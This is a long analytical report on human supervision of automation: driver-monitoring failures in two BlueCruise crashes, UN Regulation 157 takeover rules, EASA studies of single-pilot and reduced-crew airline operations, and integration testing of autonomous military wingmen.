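After the Tempe crash, the obvious remedy was a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. The cars in the two crashes covered by the NTSB's 2026 report both had one. They were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but requires them to keep their eyes on the road. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, one hit a stationary car at about 75 mph. In Philadelphia eight days later, the other hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph. The crashes killed three people. The records show no braking or steering by either driver or either car before impact.

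Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, sensor data from a sign or a bridge can resemble data from a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous. Automatic emergency braking remained on, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the system's detection confidence to be high enough to trigger it in such conditions. So the engineers knew about this limit and relied on the driver to compensate for it, although the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

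The camera system in both cars issued an alert when the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road could restart the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds out of every 5.1, or 96% of the time, without an alert.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, he glanced at the central screen three times, for four seconds in total, and at the road three times, for one second in total. The system classified him as attentive. It had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and over the last half-minute he looked away for somewhere between 14 and 20 seconds.

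The Philadelphia driver was facing forward, but probably looking at a phone she was holding at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The camera was not solely to blame, because the driver was also impaired by alcohol and travelling 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

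In each case, the car just ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles, though in Philadelphia its driver then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. An alert person could have seen the hazard but would have had little time to respond.

Stricter monitoring already exists. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars whose monitoring meets these standards, among others:

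- an alert after three seconds of looking away;
- detection of repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds in any 30, with a reset only after two seconds of looking at the road;
- detection of a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

The San Antonio driver would have reached the ten-second total unless a two-second look at the road had reset it. The NTSB asked Ford to make similar changes in new vehicles and asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to require them of all manufacturers. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, which is about what the system does when it works as designed.

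Two crashes cannot show how dangerous hands-free driving is overall. By January 2025, NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving the Fords under investigation and comparable models. These figures don't give a crash rate because they don't include the distance those cars drove. For comparison, investigators would also need the crash rate of similar cars that people drove by hand on the same roads.

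Better cameras should catch more drivers who look at phones and screens, but they can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. If an alert arrives just before a crash, the driver may see the danger but have no time to avoid it.

### Practice and active control

Regular hand-flying is the usual remedy for fading skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Research suggests that this helps, but not quite with the skills that most need it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand-flying, such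 as keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out the next step in a route, and recognising a failed instrument.

That matches Air France 447 fairly well, since recognising what had failed mattered at least as much as skill with the stick. An hour of hand-flying on a clear day exercises the hands and eyes, but practising the diagnosis requires a simulator and a failure that the pilots don't know is coming. Practice also helped in the driving studies, where drivers took control a full second faster the second time, so measurements of practised people are too optimistic.

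Another approach is to keep the human involved in the task, so that they don't have to resume it after a period of disengagement. The NTSB cites research in which systems that let the driver steer along with the automation held the lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. Designers who choose this kind of shared control accept slightly worse routine performance for a better chance that the driver will cope when the automation fails, which is rare. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often those failures happen, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer the smoother ride of automation that steers alone.

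Pritchett would rather have the machine tune the radios and run the routine system checks, and she dislikes being left as "the checklist follower". This would give the vigilance task to the machine, which doesn't get bored. But it could raise the pilot's workload, and reducing that workload was one of the reasons for automating the flying.

### Machines that ask for help

If a machine could detect its own limits, the human wouldn't have to watch for them. But real cases are so rare that most alarms are false, as they are when detecting an incapacitated pilot.

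Suppose an automated system reaches a limit once in 10,000 hours and checks itself once an hour. The check detects 99% of limits and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing is wrong. Over 10,000 hours, the system will raise about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

An airline pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get eight false alarms a year and a real one about every 12 years, so it would be natural to start dismissing them. For half the alarms to be real, designers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01% per check. Checking more often produces more false alarms unless each check also becomes more accurate. One check a minute at the same 1% false alarm rate would produce 6,000 false alarms for every real limit.

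A second test that runs only after the first alarm could get close to the target. If it also had a 1% false alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, both would give a false alarm only once in 10,000 hours. But their errors are not independent if both tests read the same iced-up sensor.

The harm from false alarms depends on what each one requires the pilot to do. An alarm that has the pilot look at a display for ten seconds every hundred hours adds almost no work, and might even keep the pilot in practice. An alarm that abruptly hands over the controls could cause a crash. If one such handover in a thousand did, the 100 false alarms for each real limit would cause an average of 0.1 crashes, and the warning would have to prevent more than that to be worth having.

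The 99% detection figure is also optimistic. The Uber software detected the danger too late to alert the driver, and the sensors in the two Fords never triggered emergency braking. A machine can request a takeover when it reaches a limit it can detect, such as the end of a mapped road or a blocked camera, but not when it has misread the scene and calculates that there is no danger.

### Regulation 157

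The rules for automated lane keeping cover both how the system asks the driver for help and what it does if the driver does not respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that drive the car within its lane while the driver does something else, as far as national law permits. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original rule limited them to 60 kilometres per hour, but a version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130.

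When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over. At 130 kilometres per hour, or 36 metres per second, an unanswered demand would go like this:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Issues the demand, switches off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 | 144 | Has to have escalated the warning by now |
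| 10 | 361 | May begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre": hazard lights on, braking at up to 4 m/s² |
| 19 | 524 | Stands still, in its lane or in a safer place if it can reach one |

A system must give the driver at least ten seconds, and may give longer. If the end of the permitted road is known in advance, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point, which at full speed means at least 524 metres away.

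Sudden hazards don't allow such notice. If the car detects fallen cargo 150 metres ahead, it will get there in about four seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to deal with the hazard itself, which here means braking at about 4.3 metres per second squared. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve. By contrast, United Nations rules for driver assistance treat these systems as SAE Level 2, so the driver has to catch what the system misses.

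The car must also monitor the driver. It has to find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after 15 more seconds it has to issue a transition demand. If the driver falls asleep at full speed, the car could still travel more than two kilometres before it stops. During a demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead.

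This greatly weakens the argument against human backups, because a driver who fails to respond no longer directly causes a crash. But after a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet all the requirements. The safe outcome may also be a car stopped in a motorway lane, the kind of obstacle that both Fords hit.

The checks on the driver cover hands, eyes and posture, but no camera can confirm that the driver has understood why they need to take over. Allowing ten seconds for the takeover is in line with the time judged adequate in one review. It would not have been enough for the Air France crew, who had just over four minutes and did not recover.

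### Removing the need to take over

The most complete answer is a machine that never needs a human to take over at short notice. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted global rules for fully autonomous driving systems that set common safety requirements and a shared way of testing whether vehicles meet them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. Driverless taxis already work without a takeover, because the car can wait for its remote assistants, who mostly give it advice.

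Smaller steps in the same direction help ordinary drivers. A new US standard for automatic emergency braking covers stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night. Both BlueCruise crashes involved this combination. A car that meets the standard would not depend on the driver alone to see a stopped car.

An aircraft cannot pull over. A car at 130 kilometres per hour needs nine seconds of moderate braking to stop, but an airliner at 35,000 feet needs more than 20 minutes to descend and land, even with a runway in the right place. Over the middle of the Atlantic, the nearest runway may be hours away. An automatic system would have to keep flying safely for all that time, despite whatever had failed. On Air France 447, the first thing to fail was the airspeed measurement, which the autopilot needed to fly.

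## Cross-checking and the second pilot

Having two pilots is one safeguard when an airliner's automation fails. One flies while the other monitors, talks to controllers and reads the checklists. Monitoring includes cross-checking, which means comparing another person's action or decision with what it should be, early enough to correct it. If a controller clears the aircraft to 36,000 feet and the flying pilot dials in 39,000, a colleague who heard the clearance can object before the aircraft climbs too far.

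Redundancy means having a spare that can do the same job, but a spare pilot asleep in a bunk can't notice a wrong altitude. Dividing the work between two pilots reduces each one's workload but doesn't make either of them check the other.

Suppose a pilot enters the wrong altitude once in 1,000 entries, and a colleague catches nine out of ten of these errors. One entry in 10,000 then stays wrong. But if a fifth of the errors arise because both pilots misheard the controller, the colleague cannot catch those, and the rate of uncorrected errors nearly triples, to 2.8 in 10,000. Pilots who check their own work cannot catch any error that comes from their own misunderstanding. The three pilots on Asiana flight 214 had the same problem, because they all believed that the autothrottle would hold the speed.

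### How much of the job systems can do

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes cross-checking as a guard against slips, lapses and mistakes. Dialling in the wrong number is a slip, forgetting to dial one in is a lapse, and heading for a closed airport in the belief that it is open is a mistake. A computer can catch the slip if the clearance arrived as a digital message, by comparing the message with the number dialled. Judging a choice of airport requires knowledge of the weather, the runway, the state of the aircraft and what the pilot is trying to achieve. Zon and Roelen expect systems to check some predictable tasks, but certainly not every task and decision with current technology.

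| What a second pilot does | What present systems can do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Catches errors | Warn of some wrong settings and prompt checklist steps | A check on most decisions |
| Offers another judgement | Choose an airport in an emergency, in some light aircraft | A grasp of unusual situations |
| Shares the load | Fly the aircraft, diagnose many faults and list the actions | The ability to take over whatever task the pilot has no time for |
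| Replaces an incapacitated colleague | Descend after a loss of cabin pressure and, in some light aircraft, land | Reliable detection of a pilot who is only partly incapacitated |

US records from 1980 to 1989 show how much it matters that a second pilot can take over. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites 51 cases of a pilot becoming incapacitated on a scheduled airline flight, and in all of them the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations.

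Even a pilot in the next seat can be slow to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen use that average as the standard for a machine that watches a lone pilot in cruise. A 90-second delay would be far too long near the ground, because an airliner on a normal approach descends the last 1,000 feet in about 80 seconds.

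Sudden collapse is rare, but milder impairment seems to be common. Pilots in a European survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and Roelen and van Droogenbroeck assume the answers include cases of severe tiredness. The other pilot can deal with such tiredness by starting a conversation or taking the controls.

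### Two proposals for smaller crews

On long flights, airlines carry one or two extra pilots so that some can rest while two stay at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would be alone at the controls during cruise while the other slept, so a long flight would need fewer pilots. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), a large airliner would have one pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

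Airline pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls while a colleague visits the toilet or takes "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit seat followed by 20 minutes to recover. The proposed eMCO periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, and airlines would plan flights around them.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether either arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it, and the German Aerospace Centre ran two simulator experiments.

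### Nine crews in an A350

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in which nine crews each flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. After a briefing, the captain left for a coffee bar or a meeting room. The other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone and could call the captain back by pressing a button. Captains returned within four minutes, but for 15 minutes after the call they could only observe and be briefed. This wait simulated the time needed to recover from sleep, although none of the captains had slept.

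The medical emergency began off Portugal, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew reported after 10 minutes that a passenger was dizzy, after 20 that the passenger was unconscious, and after 30 that the passenger was recovering. After about 35 minutes the passenger was critically ill and a doctor wanted to land. Meanwhile, crosswinds closed Lisbon, the most likely place to divert. Four lone pilots called the captain after the first or second report, and five waited for the last. Those who called early tended to have less to do, because they could share the replanning.

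The other emergency happened over the North Atlantic, on a flight from Munich to San Francisco. One hydraulic system overheated, and the lone pilot had to switch off its pumps and call the captain. As the captain sat down, a second hydraulic system lost fluid. The autopilot still worked, but the aircraft needed a longer runway, and the cockpit display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

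In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted without waiting for the captain to return and complete the 15 minutes. The crews later changed four of those decisions. In one case the lone pilot had headed for Lisbon, having overlooked its closure. He found the error while explaining his decision to the captain, and they went to Faro instead, a few minutes further on. The captain had also missed the closure and asked for directions to Lisbon. The notice had arrived while he was away, so he had little independent information to offer. Having to explain the decision seems to have helped the lone pilot more than anything the captain knew.

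The changes may not have improved the crews' choices. The crew-by-crew records suggest that three of the four changes followed the hydraulic failure, and that two of these were from a nearer airport to London, which added about an hour of flying. Three crews had left the thrust reversers, which still worked, out of their landing calculations, and by those calculations only London had a long enough runway. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews had forgotten the reversers or wanted a safety margin. Both pilots were in the cockpit when they chose London, so if the choice was an error, having a second pilot did not prevent it.

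The waiting rule worked poorly. Captains acted too early in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic ones, for example by calculating landing distances or joining in the decision. Several pilots called a fixed wait artificial. One lone pilot who did wait kept flying towards Iceland until his captain could take part, which put the British airports further out of reach. At 900 kilometres per hour, an aircraft travels 225 kilometres during a 15-minute wait.

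The early help probably made the lone pilots' work easier than the procedure intended. Even so, their median rating of mental workload was 7.9 out of 10 in the hydraulic failure, compared with 3.0 in the medical emergency. Niedermeier and Buch report that three pilots rated it between 8 and 10, and conclude that they were approaching or reaching their limits. The individual ratings include a fourth pilot at exactly 8, and two at zero. One lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and attributed the mistake to workload. A second automatic warning alerted him to it, as a colleague might have, and he switched the autopilot back on.

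The pilots also rated their own situational awareness. These are typical scores, on a scale that runs up to 70:

| Emergency | Lone pilot, before the captain resumed duty | Same pilot, afterwards | Captain, before resuming duty | Captain, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39.0 | 44.7 | 49.6 | 48.3 |
| Hydraulic | 32.8 | 37.4 | 46.9 | 38.6 |

Captains who had missed the start of the emergency rated their own situation awareness higher than did the pilots who had been present throughout. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) subtracts the demands of the situation from the score, so captains who mostly watch can score well despite gaps in what they know. Niedermeier and Buch don't consider the ratings entirely meaningful.

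They also warn that nine crews are too few to say how likely any of these hazards is. One lone pilot in nine chose a closed airport, but by the usual statistical margin the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 50%. The experiment also had no crews who faced the same emergencies with both pilots present from the start, so it can't measure how much more often things go wrong with one pilot.

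### Waking up to an engine fire

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Earlier research found that it can last up to 35 minutes. For *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) had pilots sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator. In ten months they recruited five crews, half the number planned. The crews arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. The captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat with electrodes on his face.

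For three of the crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer early. An engine caught fire about four minutes after the first officer woke. The other two first officers woke on schedule, had 20 minutes to recover, and faced the fire about an hour after waking. The table gives the average time from the start of the fire.

| Action | Soon after waking (min) | About an hour after waking (min) |
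|---|---|---|
| Crew presses the fire button | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Crew releases the first extinguisher | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Crew releases the second extinguisher | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Fire warning clears | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The urgent actions took about the same time in both groups. The groups differed in how long they took to clear the warning, but that step is not urgent, and much of the difference came from one crew that took 11 minutes. But one of the three first officers who woke early judged himself unfit to act. His captain did both jobs and finished the procedure, checking his own work as best he could without a cross-check from a second pilot.

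The fire drill was also a mild test of sleep inertia. Sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, and the sleepers whose electrodes worked had woken from light sleep. It may impair the choice of where to land more than it impairs a practised drill, but the study had too few crews to analyse those decisions.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone as the other pilot napped, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. The early start and the ban on coffee and snacks may explain much of this, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake for comparison. Still, one captain suggested that the tired pilot at the controls could be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken. Longer naps would also increase the time that pilots spend flying alone.

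A lone pilot also faces practical difficulties unrelated to alertness. The pilot has to stay strapped in, in case of turbulence, but healthy pilots take a toilet break a little more than every two hours on average. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet is worse, because people have only 15 to 30 seconds to act usefully. Zon and Roelen consider it unclear whether a sleeping pilot could wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

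### A colleague on the ground

NASA has studied whether someone on the ground could support a lone airline pilot. In the experiments that Battiste and colleagues describe, ground pilots could help with diversions, but separated crews lost track of who was doing what. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck draw on NASA's work to compare two arrangements. They dismiss giving each flight its own ground pilot throughout, because it saves nobody's time and makes communication harder. In the other arrangement, one operator watches several flights and gives full attention to any that gets into trouble.

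Flights can share an operator as long as they rarely need help at the same time. Suppose one operator covers ten flights, and each independently needs full attention 2% of the time. Two or more will need it at once about 1.6% of the time. But a storm that closes a large airport could affect most of the ten flights together.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also use a scheme from a 2015 NASA presentation that separates the condition of the pilot from the condition of the flight. An operator on the ground is most useful when the pilot is well but the flight is in trouble, because two people can then share the planning. If the pilot is incapacitated, the operator may have to direct the aircraft through a data link that can fail or be attacked. The aircraft would still have to stabilise and guide itself because of the link's delay.

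For this reason, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that an airliner with a single pilot must in practice be able to fly autonomously, and to choose an airport and land there. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft but would occasionally have to make sudden decisions about events the designers had not foreseen. That is close to the job Bainbridge warned about in 1983. A ground operator would have much the same job, with long quiet periods and abrupt bursts of work.

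### The June 2025 conclusion

Zon and Roelen conclude in their June 2025 final report that a level of safety equivalent to that of normal two-pilot crews "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO. EASA's summary limits this conclusion to current cockpit designs and the scope of the research. For SiPO, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list incapacitation, pilot inactivity, cross-checking and ground support as significant issues to resolve first.

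The conclusion concerns missing evidence and does not quantify any extra risk. Some of that evidence was missing because manufacturers had not supplied details of their planned systems. Zon and Roelen acknowledge repeatedly that they therefore could not estimate how well those systems would support a crew. Airbus, Dassault and Embraer did belong to the study's consultation group, as did pilots' associations (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). But the experiments tested a generic procedure in today's cockpits, which differ from those the manufacturers are proposing.

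### The case for eMCO and the case against

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the second pilot's absence during cruise. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said an aircraft flown this way should manage incapacitation and drowsiness, simplify the pilot's work, help with system failures, cope better with abnormal events, reduce the risk of error, preserve the pilot's role, and allow a safe toilet break.

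The experiments give this case some support. All nine lone pilots in the A350 switched off the correct pumps. Pilots said afterwards that the well-organised checklists kept those actions manageable, though they expected the same failure to be much harder in an older Airbus. A resting pilot is still on board and can help within minutes. Automatic checks also have advantages over human ones, since a computer doesn't get bored or hesitate to contradict a captain. If eMCO gave pilots more sleep without lengthening their working day, they might be fresher for the landing, when both would be at the controls.

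Pilots' unions reply that the second pilot is a working safety system and that nobody has demonstrated a replacement. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined their campaign against eMCO. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, who argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and take over if one is incapacitated. The experiments also support this case. An accidental autopilot disconnection, a diversion to a closed airport and a first officer unfit to help all occurred among just 14 crews.

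The unions also see a commercial motive. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* quotes Juan-Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association, who argues that eMCO does not address any safety gap and that new technology should complement a crew of two. The article also says that Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, would like single-pilot Boeing 737s, which makes it harder to dismiss the fear that eMCO is a first step toward single-pilot flying. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that if airlines used the extra rest to schedule longer flights, waking a colleague early could leave the crew without enough legal working hours to reach the destination, giving a lone pilot a reason to delay waking them.

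The manufacturers have a financial interest in selling aircraft and the unions in keeping jobs, so their motives do little to settle the argument. Sara Nelson, who chairs the federation's civil aviation section, overstates the case against eMCO when she says "one pilot means no backup", because a second pilot is asleep nearby. But that pilot may arrive too late if the cabin suddenly loses pressure. On present evidence, the unions have the stronger argument because the manufacturers want credit for systems whose performance they have not shown, though better systems could change that.

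EASA has decided to introduce such systems while keeping both pilots. Since the 2025 edition of its European Plan for Aviation Safety, its rulemaking has focused on advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, and it will consider smaller crews only if the technology is shown to improve safety there. Airlines could, for instance, record how often an automatic checker also catches the errors that pilots catch in each other's work, without relying on the checker to prevent an accident. In December 2026, eMCO was still a proposal.

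### The Citation exemptions

For more than 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets whose certification requires two. In September 2026, the agency stopped issuing these exemptions and announced that it would rescind existing ones (*Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions*, 2026). It cited safety concerns and a review that had found widespread non-compliance with the exemptions' conditions. Pilots who had obtained their single-pilot endorsements from exempted training companies had to stop flying these aircraft alone.

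The decision covers older models in the Citation 500 series that the FAA certified under its rules for large transport aircraft. Related models that it certified under its rules for smaller aircraft can still fly with one pilot if they carry additional equipment, so the FAA has not rejected single-pilot jets in general.

When the FAA granted the first exemption in 1984, it had no data specifically showing that one pilot was less safe than two in these aircraft, and it expected the exemption to provide some. An automatically generated summary of *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) says single-pilot Citations had twice the accident rate of two-pilot ones, and mentions improper training and falsified records. Even if those details are right, the comparison cannot separate the effect of flying alone from that of poor training. The case does show a weakness in replacing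 a second pilot with extra conditions, which don't protect anyone if people ignore them. The A350 captains who cut short their 15-minute wait showed the same weakness on a smaller scale.

Business aviation and Citation pilots' groups asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026). Within days they also asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group (Ryan, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*, 2026). In October, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford acknowledged that the decision had looked abrupt but maintained that it rested on years of data. He agreed to continue the discussion (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026) and suggested that additional training and changes to the aircraft might be worth considering (Ryan, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, 2026).

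## Integration problems reported by test programmes

An autonomous system has to work with aircraft, radios and procedures that other people designed, often decades earlier. An integration failure occurs when the combined system does not work even though every part meets its specification.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 after its engineers reused Ariane 4's navigation unit. The unit stored a value related to horizontal speed in a format with a maximum of 32,767. That was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. About 37 seconds after engine ignition, the value exceeded that maximum, and the unit and its identical backup both shut down. The flight computer processed a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection, and the rocket broke up. The official inquiry found that the unit's specification did not include Ariane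 5's trajectory.

In a component fault, by contrast, one part breaks or does not do its job. An F-16 of the US Air Force's Thunderbirds display team crashed on a Californian lake bed in December 2025, and the pilot ejected. Investigators found that turned compressor vanes had set off a chain of engine damage that left too little thrust to stay airborne (Satam, 2026, *Turned Compressor Vanes Led to Loss of Thrust in Thunderbird F-16*). In an operator error, the equipment works and a person misuses it. A light attack aircraft crashed in October 2025 after a trainee pilot accidentally shut off the fuel (D'Urso, 2026, *Pilot's Accidental Fuel Shutoff Caused OA-1K Skyraider II Crash*).

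These categories of failure need different remedies. Mechanics can inspect vanes and instructors can retrain pilots, but retesting the Ariane unit to its old specification would have found nothing wrong. Accidents often involve more than one category. The OA-1K investigators, for example, also listed an overloaded trainee and poor crew communication.

### The Eglin flights

Eglin Air Force Base in Florida operates two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets similar in size and layout to the new wingmen. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot in the base's flight test squadron, described their use at the 2026 forum that Aerospace America covered. The team first checked basic navigation and safety, then flew one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range with software agents ranging from fixed scripts to neural networks trained by trial and error. In the latest test, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s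 in a two-against-two scenario.

Running the tests in this order makes faults easier to trace. The early flights connect the software to an airframe, the intercepts add an opponent, and the last test adds human pilots who must also fly their own aircraft. A problem that first appears in the last test probably involves the pilots, their displays or their radios.

The last test was meant to examine pilots' workload and situational awareness while they flew one aircraft and directed others. The F-22 flights with a single drone had not answered that question. The Eglin team produced recommendations for cockpit displays, including how to show the autonomy's intended actions and current state. Aerospace America gives no workload measurements, so the test is better evidence of what pilots want to see than of how many wingmen they can direct.

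McMullen told the forum that integrating the AI agents with old hardware, data links and requirements written without autonomy in mind had been harder than creating the agents. This is one officer's judgement, and the report of it includes no examples, but each of these could plausibly cause trouble.

Older cockpits are awkward for directing an autonomous wingman. The F-16's, for example, has no screen or switch designed for the task. Adding a tablet avoids rebuilding the cockpit, but the pilot may then have to compare the wingman's plan on the tablet with the radar picture on another screen.

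Data links built for people may carry too little information for machines. Link 16, the usual data link between NATO fighters, divides time into 12-second frames and assigns each participant slots in which to transmit. An aircraft that reports its position once per frame at 250 metres per second flies three kilometres between reports. Such reports can show a pilot roughly where friendly aircraft are, but they are too infrequent for a program to hold close formation. Link 16 messages also have fixed formats. If no format has a field to explain why a wingman turned away, engineers have to define a new message or use another link.

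A radar and an autonomous co-pilot can each meet their requirements and still not work together properly. Suppose a radar must show the pilot each target on 95% of its sweeps and makes one sweep every two seconds. A pilot assumes that a target missing from one sweep is still there, but a program that treats every sweep as complete would drop the target about once every 40 seconds. Engineers can easily fix this by having the program keep a missing target for a few sweeps, but they won't discover the problem by testing the radar and the program separately.

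McMullen hopes such tests will give full acquisition programmes more realistic requirements. Stand-in aircraft are a cheap way to find these problems early. The US Navy also uses them. Its aviation acquisition command, NAVAIR (2026), describes a BQM-177A target drone that flew a mission autonomously beyond its remote operator's sight, after 16 months of work with Shield AI. But tests on a stand-in can't reveal faults specific to the final aircraft, such as an error in its autopilot.

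### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The US Air Force divides a wingman's software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely by handling the stabilising loop and the basic part of guidance. Mission autonomy chooses the tactics and manoeuvres that carry out the human's order, and sends instructions to the flight software. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with wingmen, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

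Mission software connects to the aircraft through a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The standard is meant to let any compliant mission software run on any compliant aircraft, and to let developers change tactics often without putting the aircraft's flight software at risk. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced production contracts for its first wingmen and a marketplace for mission software from six vendors. Connecting six vendors' programs to two aircraft types individually would take 12 separate connections, while a common standard takes eight, one for each program and one for each aircraft type.

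A standard reduces the work of building the connections, but all 12 pairings still need testing, because a standard can fix the format of an instruction without fixing all of its effects. Suppose the mission software requests a 5 g turn at 200 metres per second, and the flight software allows only 3 g because the wingman is carrying a heavy load. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g√(n² − 1)), where V is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and n the load in g. The requested turn has a radius of about 830 metres, but the wingman flies one of about 1,440. Both programs have worked correctly, yet the wingman is now hundreds of metres from its planned position, perhaps in another aircraft's path. Designers can prevent this by having the flight software report its current limits and the mission software use them when it plans.

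### Two mission systems in one flight

On 24 February 2026, Anduril flew its YFQ-44A prototype with two mission systems in one sortie. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of test cards (written instructions for individual tests). Anduril then switched to its own mission software, Lattice, which completed the same tests before the aircraft returned to land. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) adds that Hivemind handled mission updates in flight.

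The flight is good evidence that the interface works, because two companies' programs could each read the aircraft's data and send instructions that its flight software accepted, and the aircraft didn't have to land to switch between them. The other prototype, the YFQ-42A, also flew a trial of the standard that month, using Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*, the aircraft carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours.

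In the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter acquisition, says such work proves that the service is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". That claim was a little premature, because the Air Force was not considering Lattice for its first batch of wingmen when the YFQ-44A flew, so only one of the two programs on that flight was a candidate.

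Two programs can pass the same test cards and still behave differently. Suppose a card requires the wingman to reach a point behind a target within 60 seconds. One program might turn left and climb, while the other turns right and descends. Both pass, but a pilot flying a kilometre to the wingman's left needs to know which manoeuvre to expect. If ground crews changed the software overnight, a pilot could give the same order as the day before and get a different manoeuvre. That would be a form of mode confusion, in which the pilot mistakes one program for another rather than one autothrottle mode for another.

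Hivemind had also finished its tests before Lattice began, so Lattice did not have to take over an unfinished task. If the switch had happened during a search, Hivemind would have had to pass on the tracks it had flown, the targets it was following and the limits the pilot had set. If a limit such as "stay outside that ring" were lost in the switch, the pilot might still believe it applied.

A common interface makes predictable behaviour easier to achieve, because the Air Force could give every vendor the same named plays and test how each vendor's system performs them. It would have to specify how a wingman carries out each play as well as the result. For example, a useful standard might require a wingman to announce that it is about to cross in front of the pilot's aircraft.

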